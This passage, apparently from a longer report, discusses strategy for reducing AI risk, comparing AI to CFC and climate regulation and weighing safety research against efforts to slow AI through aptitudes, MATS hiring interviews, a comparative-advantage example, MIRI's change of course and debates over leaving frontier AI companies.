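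The costs of restraint are less favourable for AI than they were for CFCs. CFCs made up only a small part of the price of a refrigerator, so customers barely noticed when the replacement cost several times as much. The large producers also had something better to sell. AI companies have no safe substitute for superintelligence ready. The nearest equivalent is their existing models, which they could sell to more customers if a rule freed chips from capabilities research. A limit on every company would also save each of them some of the money they spend on racing, so the leader might well support it. Maxwell and Briscoe think environmentalists should welcome such alliances between "the green and the greedy". Governments can still tax part of the gain, as Congress did with the windfall profits from CFCs.

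AI developers may be more careful than oil companies because they would also suffer the worst outcome, extinction. But this motive is weakened because a developer who takes a risk gets much of the profit and bears only a tiny part of the total loss. Climate change is also unfair in a way that extinction would not be. The countries that emitted most are often not the ones that suffer most, and countries have argued for decades about who should pay.

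The biggest weakness of comparing AI to climate change is that climate scientists had a well-tested theory long before they saw much damage. They knew how carbon dioxide traps heat, could measure how much was in the air and could estimate how much warming to expect. AI researchers have no theory that connects a model's size or training to the chance that people will lose control of it. People who cite climate change as proof that governments should have listened to the warnings are also judging those warnings after most of them came true. Other feared dangers proved small, including those that led biologists to halt some recombinant DNA research in 1974.

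The speed of AI development, however, favors early action. Governments took 13 years to get from the first ozone warning to a treaty. That delay was tolerable because the damage built up slowly and the chemicals could not improve themselves, as AI systems might. If AI goes from worrying accidents to uncontrollable systems in only a year or two, even a response as fast as the one to the ozone hole would come too late.

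## Aptitudes, careers and the division of labour

If there is only a year or two to act on AI risk, most people will have to use the skills they already have. Someone who is good at running experiments may be a poor lobbyist, and few diplomats could train a neural network. The right choice between slowing AI and doing safety research can therefore differ from person to person. A researcher who believes that slowing AI matters more can still be right to keep doing safety research.

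### Kinds of work and the abilities they need

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, tends to start from a problem and work towards particular jobs that would help. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, preferred to start from the person. In *My current impressions on career choice for longtermists* (2021), he advised people who care about the far future to build an aptitude, such as managing an organisation well, weighing competing claims or explaining ideas to people who don't yet accept them. People can develop these aptitudes in many kinds of job and later apply them to several causes.

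In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, Karnofsky says that even a skill with no direct use can help, because people who are very good at something get to know others who are. According to 80,000 Hours, he thinks people should combine his approach with another, and ideally several more, since any single one could miss something important.

Personal fit, which is how well someone would do a job compared with the people who usually take it, matters in both approaches. Suppose the average policy job does twice as much good as the average research job. Someone who would be average at policy but three times as productive as a typical researcher should still do research.

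| Work | What it takes | Use in safety research | Use in slowing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing research directions | Original ideas and the judgment to drop bad ones | New approaches to alignment | Ways to verify a limit on AI research |
| Running experiments | Fast coding and a sense of what to test next | Trials of training methods | Measurements of how fast AI is improving |
| Engineering | Experience with large, shared codebases | Monitoring of AI agents | Tamper-proof records of chip use |
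| Policy | Knowledge of how governments work, and patience with partial wins | Public funding and safety standards | Laws that limit capabilities research |
| Diplomacy | Knowledge of other countries and their officials' trust | Shared reports of accidents | A treaty with inspections |
| Organising | Managing people and projects | Research groups | Coalitions and campaigns |
| Public communication | Clear explanations for people who don't already agree | Wider understanding of results | Public support for a pause |

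Every aptitude in the table is useful both for slowing AI development and for speeding up safety research. The common picture, in which technical people do research and everyone else campaigns for a slowdown, is therefore too simple. Limiting compute requires engineers who can tell a capabilities experiment from a safety experiment, and safety research requires managers.

Diplomacy is probably the ability AI safety organisations have had least reason to develop. Karnofsky moved from Open Philanthropy to the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he wrote that one attraction was a network of people who knew international affairs, took AI risk seriously and were well outside his usual circle. He has since worked at Anthropic.

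### What safety teams want to hire

The best evidence on demand for these abilities comes from MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. In early 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 experts for MATS, including senior researchers, leaders of organisations and funders. Each interview lasted between 30 minutes and two hours. The team sorted researchers into three types.

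| Type | Strength | How to get more of them |
|---|---|---|
| Connector | Links theory to experiments and creates new research directions | Nearly impossible to hire from outside the field |
| Iterator | Runs many experiments quickly and learns from each | Often six months or more of extra training |
| Amplifier | Manages people and projects, and communicates well | Plenty outside the field |

Safety teams at the big AI companies mostly wanted iterators, because they had a large backlog of experiments. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also mostly wanted iterators, while those with 10–30 staff wanted amplifiers most. Hardly anyone wanted connectors, since a small organisation usually exists to pursue the ideas of the connector who founded it. One interviewee complained that the field had many "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good.

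MATS did another 23 interviews at the end of 2025. Employers still wanted iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over the routine work of running experiments. That forecast fits the later Anthropic experiments, in which agents tried about 150 training methods per problem. Someone who starts retraining as an iterator now may finish as the job disappears.

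The main shortage in 2025 was of senior people who could supervise others. Each can mentor only a few juniors well, so organisations with money to spend still turned away promising applicants. For policy jobs, the main gap was first-hand knowledge of government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist or how rules are made, and MATS concluded that they would have to learn much of this by working in government.

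A shortage of mentors limits how fast money can expand safety research. Suppose a senior researcher can train two juniors at a time and each junior needs four years to become senior. The number of senior researchers then triples every four years, growing by about 32% a year, however much donors give. A one-year slowdown would give the field almost a third more senior researchers by the time dangerous systems arrive. The limit matters less if AI systems can supervise or replace juniors.

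Ryan Kidd of MATS told the podcast Into AI Safety that recruiting amplifiers was the easiest way to build the field. But experienced managers seem to find the field hard to enter. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes interviews with 13 people who had an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as law, policy and operations, and who called moving into AI safety their most complicated career change. One likely explanation is that employers who can't risk a bad hire rely on recommendations from people they already trust, which newcomers lack. If so, the field could gain managers fairly quickly by changing how it hires.

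The MATS findings are weak evidence about what the world needs. They summarise impressions, the 2025 round included few policy interviews, and most interviewees were already running or funding technical work. Interviews with employers also miss the hiring needs of organisations that don't exist yet, which might include treaty negotiators.

### An example of comparative advantage

A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other valuable work to do it than someone else would. They can therefore have a comparative advantage in a job that a colleague does better. Suppose that Ana can produce 10 units of research or 4 units of policy in a year, while Ben can produce 3 units of either. Ana is better at both, but she gives up 2.5 units of research for each unit of policy and Ben gives up only one, so Ben has the comparative advantage in policy.

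Who should do what depends on *v*, the value of a unit of policy measured in units of research. The table gives their total output for three values of *v*, with the best result in bold.

| Division of work | *v* = 0.5 | *v* = 2 | *v* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both do research | **13** | 13 | 13 |
| Ana does research, Ben does policy | 11.5 | **16** | 22 |
| Ana does policy, Ben does research | 5 | 11 | 19 |
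| Both do policy | 3.5 | 14 | **28** |

Both should do research if *v* is below 1, and both should do policy if it is above 2.5. In between, Ben should do policy and Ana should do research. It is never best for Ana to do policy while Ben does research, even though she is the better policy worker. So if *v* is 2, Ana can agree that a unit of policy work is worth twice as much as a unit of research and still be right to do only research.

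The example assumes that every unit of policy work is equally valuable, but the first few people who work on a treaty probably each achieve more than the hundredth. Suppose the first three units are worth 4 each and every further unit is worth 1. If both do policy, the total falls from 28 to 16. It is now better for Ben to do policy and Ana to do research, which gives a total of 22. Diminishing returns are a strong reason for a movement to divide its effort, even if nearly all its members think one kind of work is more important.

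People also need time to learn. Suppose *v* is 2 and Ben, after years in research, would produce only one unit of policy in his first year and three in each later year. Switching then does more good only if he has more than about 16 months. Jurkovic estimates that superintelligence could well arrive by early 2028, which would leave Ben slightly less than that, counting from December 2026. Short timelines therefore favour using existing skills, even for people who find slowing AI more urgent because time is short.

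People also don't know in advance what they are good at. Ana's 4 units might average an 80% chance of producing 2 units a year and a 20% chance of producing 12. If *v* is 2, she should stay in research on the average figure. But if she spent three months in a policy job, she would lose only half a unit of research on balance, because she would produce some policy in the meantime. If the trial showed that she was exceptional, she would gain 14 units in every year that followed. A short trial is worth a lot when the range of possible results is wide. Some organisations told MATS they would like four-week work trials, which would also let them test far more candidates.

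The two kinds of work can also help or hinder each other. If each unit of Ben's policy work reduces Ana's research by one unit, perhaps because the companies he criticises stop sharing their models with her, he should do policy only if *v* is above 2 instead of 1. If each unit instead gives her enough extra time to make her research 10% more productive, his three units add as much research as he would have done himself. Policy is then at least as good a use of his year, even if it achieves nothing else.

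### A research institute that changed course

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the clearest case of an organisation switching from trying to build advanced AI to trying to make it safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they believed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky later rejected that belief, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. From 2013 it worked mainly on "agent foundations", the theory of how an ideal reasoner should think and act, and from 2017 on research that needed more engineering. In December 2020, Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that this last effort had "largely failed".

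MIRI changed its strategy in 2023 and explained why early the next year. It had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public and policymakers had responded more sensibly to warnings of extinction than it had expected. MIRI made an international agreement to halt progress its main objective, supported by public communication, and put research third. It considered policy efforts "very unlikely to save us", but everything else it knew of seemed even less likely to work.

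The reasoning fits the example of Ana and Ben. If MIRI's leaders were right that its research would achieve almost nothing, MIRI gave up very little by stopping, so switching to policy could be right even without any special talent for it. One staff member recorded a dissent on this point. They supported a short push on policy, but thought MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term was research, especially technical work on safety standards that could persuade regulators and AI companies.

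A reader asked whether people hired for technical ability could make the switch. MIRI mostly hired new people instead. In June 2024, it announced that it was parting ways with its Agent Foundations team, after its leaders considered giving the team a new focus or helping it become independent (MIRI, 2024). Abram Demski, one of the researchers, had been out of work for over a month when he wrote *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* in August. He had spent much of his research time that year on the decision, and then on looking for jobs and grants.

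MIRI set up teams for communications and for technical governance, which covers questions such as how to verify a halt. Some of the new staff had technical backgrounds. Stewart (2024), in *April 2024 Newsletter*, mentions having taught mathematics and programming before joining the communications team. MIRI spent most of 2024 hiring and training, and had little public output, according to its end-of-year update. In a review of the year, MIRI admitted that its staff also disagreed about what different audiences believed, which the head of communications considered a major obstacle to publishing anything.

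In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares, who had both been researchers, published a bestselling book on the danger of superintelligence, and the governance team helped draft a treaty to go with it. By December, MIRI (2025) had about seven people in communications, including those two, and supported only a small amount of alignment research. Members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the new strategy also attracted money. A winter fundraiser raised $3.4 million of its $6 million target, but two later gifts added $12.9 million and helped roughly triple MIRI's reserves. Dustin Moskovitz gave about 60% of the total.

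The move from research to a major public campaign therefore took about two years, even for a small organisation whose leaders wanted it. Anyone planning a similar switch in 2027 may not have that long. MIRI's experience is weaker evidence on whether the switch was right, because nobody can tell how much the book changed policy or what the departed researchers would have discovered. One critic of the change predicted that MIRI would fail to gain political influence and would put people off technical research. The first prediction now looks too pessimistic, and the growth of the technical field since then doesn't support the second.

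### Capabilities staff during a pause

A pause would free many capabilities researchers, and some advocates hope they would turn to safety. How many could switch depends on the job. MATS found that AI companies separate safety research from the work of building its results into products. The product work requires senior software engineers, and companies mostly choose them from their own staff, who already know the systems. Capabilities engineers could start on it almost immediately. Anthropic made this kind of switch in 2026 when it decided to move about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, and most of what OpenAI did during its first pause was also engineering.

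They would find experimental research harder, though their knowledge of machine learning should shorten the six months or more that MATS reported for iterators from outside. Inventing new directions would be hardest. The 2024 interviews suggest that people learn to reason about AI safety mainly by doing it for a long time, in conversation with others who do it too.

The amount of safety work a pause produces depends heavily on its length. If a company moves 1,000 people to safety research and each takes six months to become useful, a year's pause gives 500 person-years of useful work and a six-month pause gives none. A thousand people would also outnumber everyone who worked on technical AI safety in 2025, so there would be far too few senior researchers to supervise them. Companies could prepare by training some capabilities staff in advance, for example by rotating a tenth of them through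 safety teams each year. This would slow capabilities work somewhat now, but companies would have trained staff they could move at once if they had to pause.

This assumes that capabilities researchers want to work on safety. Some would rather join a competitor that was still training models, and others would use the time to think of ideas to try when the pause ended. An industry-wide pause would remove the first option, but it couldn't stop researchers from thinking, and their new ideas would add to the overhang.

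### Leaving the frontier companies

The same question of who should do what became a public dispute in the autumn of 2026. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that others had left with similar warnings before, but this time important staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that the companies might be racing towards catastrophe.

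A month later, Yoshua Bengio addressed an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicted with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the claim that each company has to get there first because only it can be trusted. For years, he wrote, he had played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm, which he now calls motivated reasoning.

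Bengio accepted that those who stay have real reasons, above all access to information and resources that nobody outside has. He has an interest in the outcome, since he founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design. He told his readers that it lacks "time, and people like you". Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025) makes a case for joining a frontier company. He thought there was a double-digit chance that AI would destroy humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. But he also thought some useful things could be done only, or much more easily, from inside. He wanted to help write the document that describes how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, and felt especially well placed to do so. He thought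 Anthropic did more good than harm, though he was less sure than he would have liked. He didn't regard this judgement as decisive, because a person can do good work in a harmful organisation. If he came to think the move was a mistake, he hoped to admit it and leave.

Carlsmith took several objections seriously:

- Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who care most about AI safety, which encourages groupthink and leaves other organisations short. He accepted that he was making this worse.
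- Employees may stop speaking freely. He negotiated the right to publish without approval unless he was writing specifically about his work at Anthropic, but expected some social pressure anyway.
- Colleagues, salary and shares can change what people believe. He planned to keep his finances in a state that would let him leave comfortably.
- His presence might make the public trust the company too much. He published his doubts partly to prevent this.

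He also answered people who think that everyone should work on restraining AI, and from outside AI companies. Most slowdowns are meant to gain time for safety research, so someone has to do that research. Employees can also help bring about a slowdown, such as by giving the public credible evidence of danger or getting their company to support regulation. The employees' letter of July 2026, for example, drew attention largely because of where its signatories worked.

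Joe Benton made the opposite move, from Anthropic's safety team to METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes colleagues who feel trapped between stopping, which would let less conscientious people take their place, and continuing, which may mean taking part in enormous harm. Benton thinks the technical tools for controlling the pace of AI are within reach, but doubts there will be the political will to use them while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening. Benton therefore chose METR, which evaluates the companies independently.

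Benton's argument and Carlsmith's can both be right because they concern different jobs. Someone outside an AI company can publish findings that embarrass it, and someone inside can change how it trains its models. Neither Benton nor Bengio suggests that people who leave should give up technical work. Bengio wants them to do different research, so leaving a company does not mean choosing slowdown over research.

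The value of staying depends on who would take the job instead. Suppose a safety researcher produces 10 units of useful work inside a company and could produce 6 outside. If a replacement would produce 7, the company loses 3 units when the researcher leaves, and 6 are gained outside. If nobody competent would take the job, the company loses 10 and the gain is still 6. The first few people to follow Bengio's advice may therefore do good by leaving, while the last few would do harm. A commenter on *Talent needs in technical AI safety* similarly argued that the case for any one safety-minded person to join OpenAI gets stronger as fewer of them want to. Another replied that junior staff have almost no power to change a company, and that a few token safety researchers help it look responsible.

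This calculation leaves out the harm a researcher's work may do. If a researcher mainly makes a dangerous model easier to sell, replacing them with someone less able could be an improvement. People who work directly on capabilities have the weakest case for staying, unless they expect to use their position to slow the company down. The case is strongest for people with specific work that only an insider can do, such as checking what models do during training.

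The remaining disagreement is largely about how hard alignment is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considers Anthropic a great company for anyone who thinks the problem is difficult but within reach of its methods. For anyone who thinks it is much harder than that, "things look rather grim for everyone", and good people inside the company will not change this much. Employees should probably decide in advance what would make them leave. Carlsmith said that being unable to write as freely as he wanted would be a strong reason for him to go. A condition about the company's conduct, such as ignoring a failed safety test, would be more useful to the public, and a group of employees who announced such a condition together would have far more influence than a single employee who quietly resigned.

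### Whether technical people undervalue slowing down

People tend to recommend work they are good at. Most early AI safety researchers came from mathematics and computer science, so they may have preferred research to a slowdown partly because they knew how to do research. Such a bias would produce the kind of double standard Grace objected to in 2022, between ambitious technical projects and coordination. Bengio's account of his own past is direct evidence that motivated reasoning happens, but it comes from only one person, and he was protecting his right to continue AI research in general, not safety research in particular.

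Surveys are consistent with the suspicion but don't confirm it. According to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers in 2024 who had presented papers at AI conferences, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. In the 2023 survey, only about 35% had wanted AI progress to be slower. The public, which would do neither job, is much keener on slowing down. But people can easily support more research when the question doesn't mention giving anything up for it, and AI researchers would lose a good deal in a slowdown. The researchers may also know something the public doesn't. Self-interest, expertise and a preference for familiar work would all produce the same pattern.

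People also had a reasonable motive, unrelated to aptitude, for choosing safety research over trying to slow AI. If ten people work on safety and 10,000 work in the AI industry, ten more safety researchers double the field, while persuading ten people to leave the industry has almost no effect. This is a good argument against trying to slow AI one researcher at a time. It doesn't apply to a law, which would affect all 10,000 at once, but until 2023 few people thought such a law was possible.

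MIRI's history is evidence against a simple version of the charge, since some of the field's most theoretical researchers became its best-known advocates of a halt. But they put policy first only after their own research had failed, as we would also expect if they were reluctant to give up work they liked. Any such bias has probably weakened, since by 2025 nearly half of the AI safety field did non-technical work, and that part was growing faster. We should be equally suspicious of the opposite bias, because talented campaigners have just as much reason to believe that the world needs campaigning.

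One way to guard against both is to separate two questions that people often answer together. The first is how valuable another unit of policy work is compared with another unit of research, which does not depend on anyone's talents. The second is what work a particular person should do, and here their talents matter a great deal. Ana can stay in research while donating to Ben's campaign, signing a letter in favour of pacing, and advising the next student who is talented at politics to work on a treaty.
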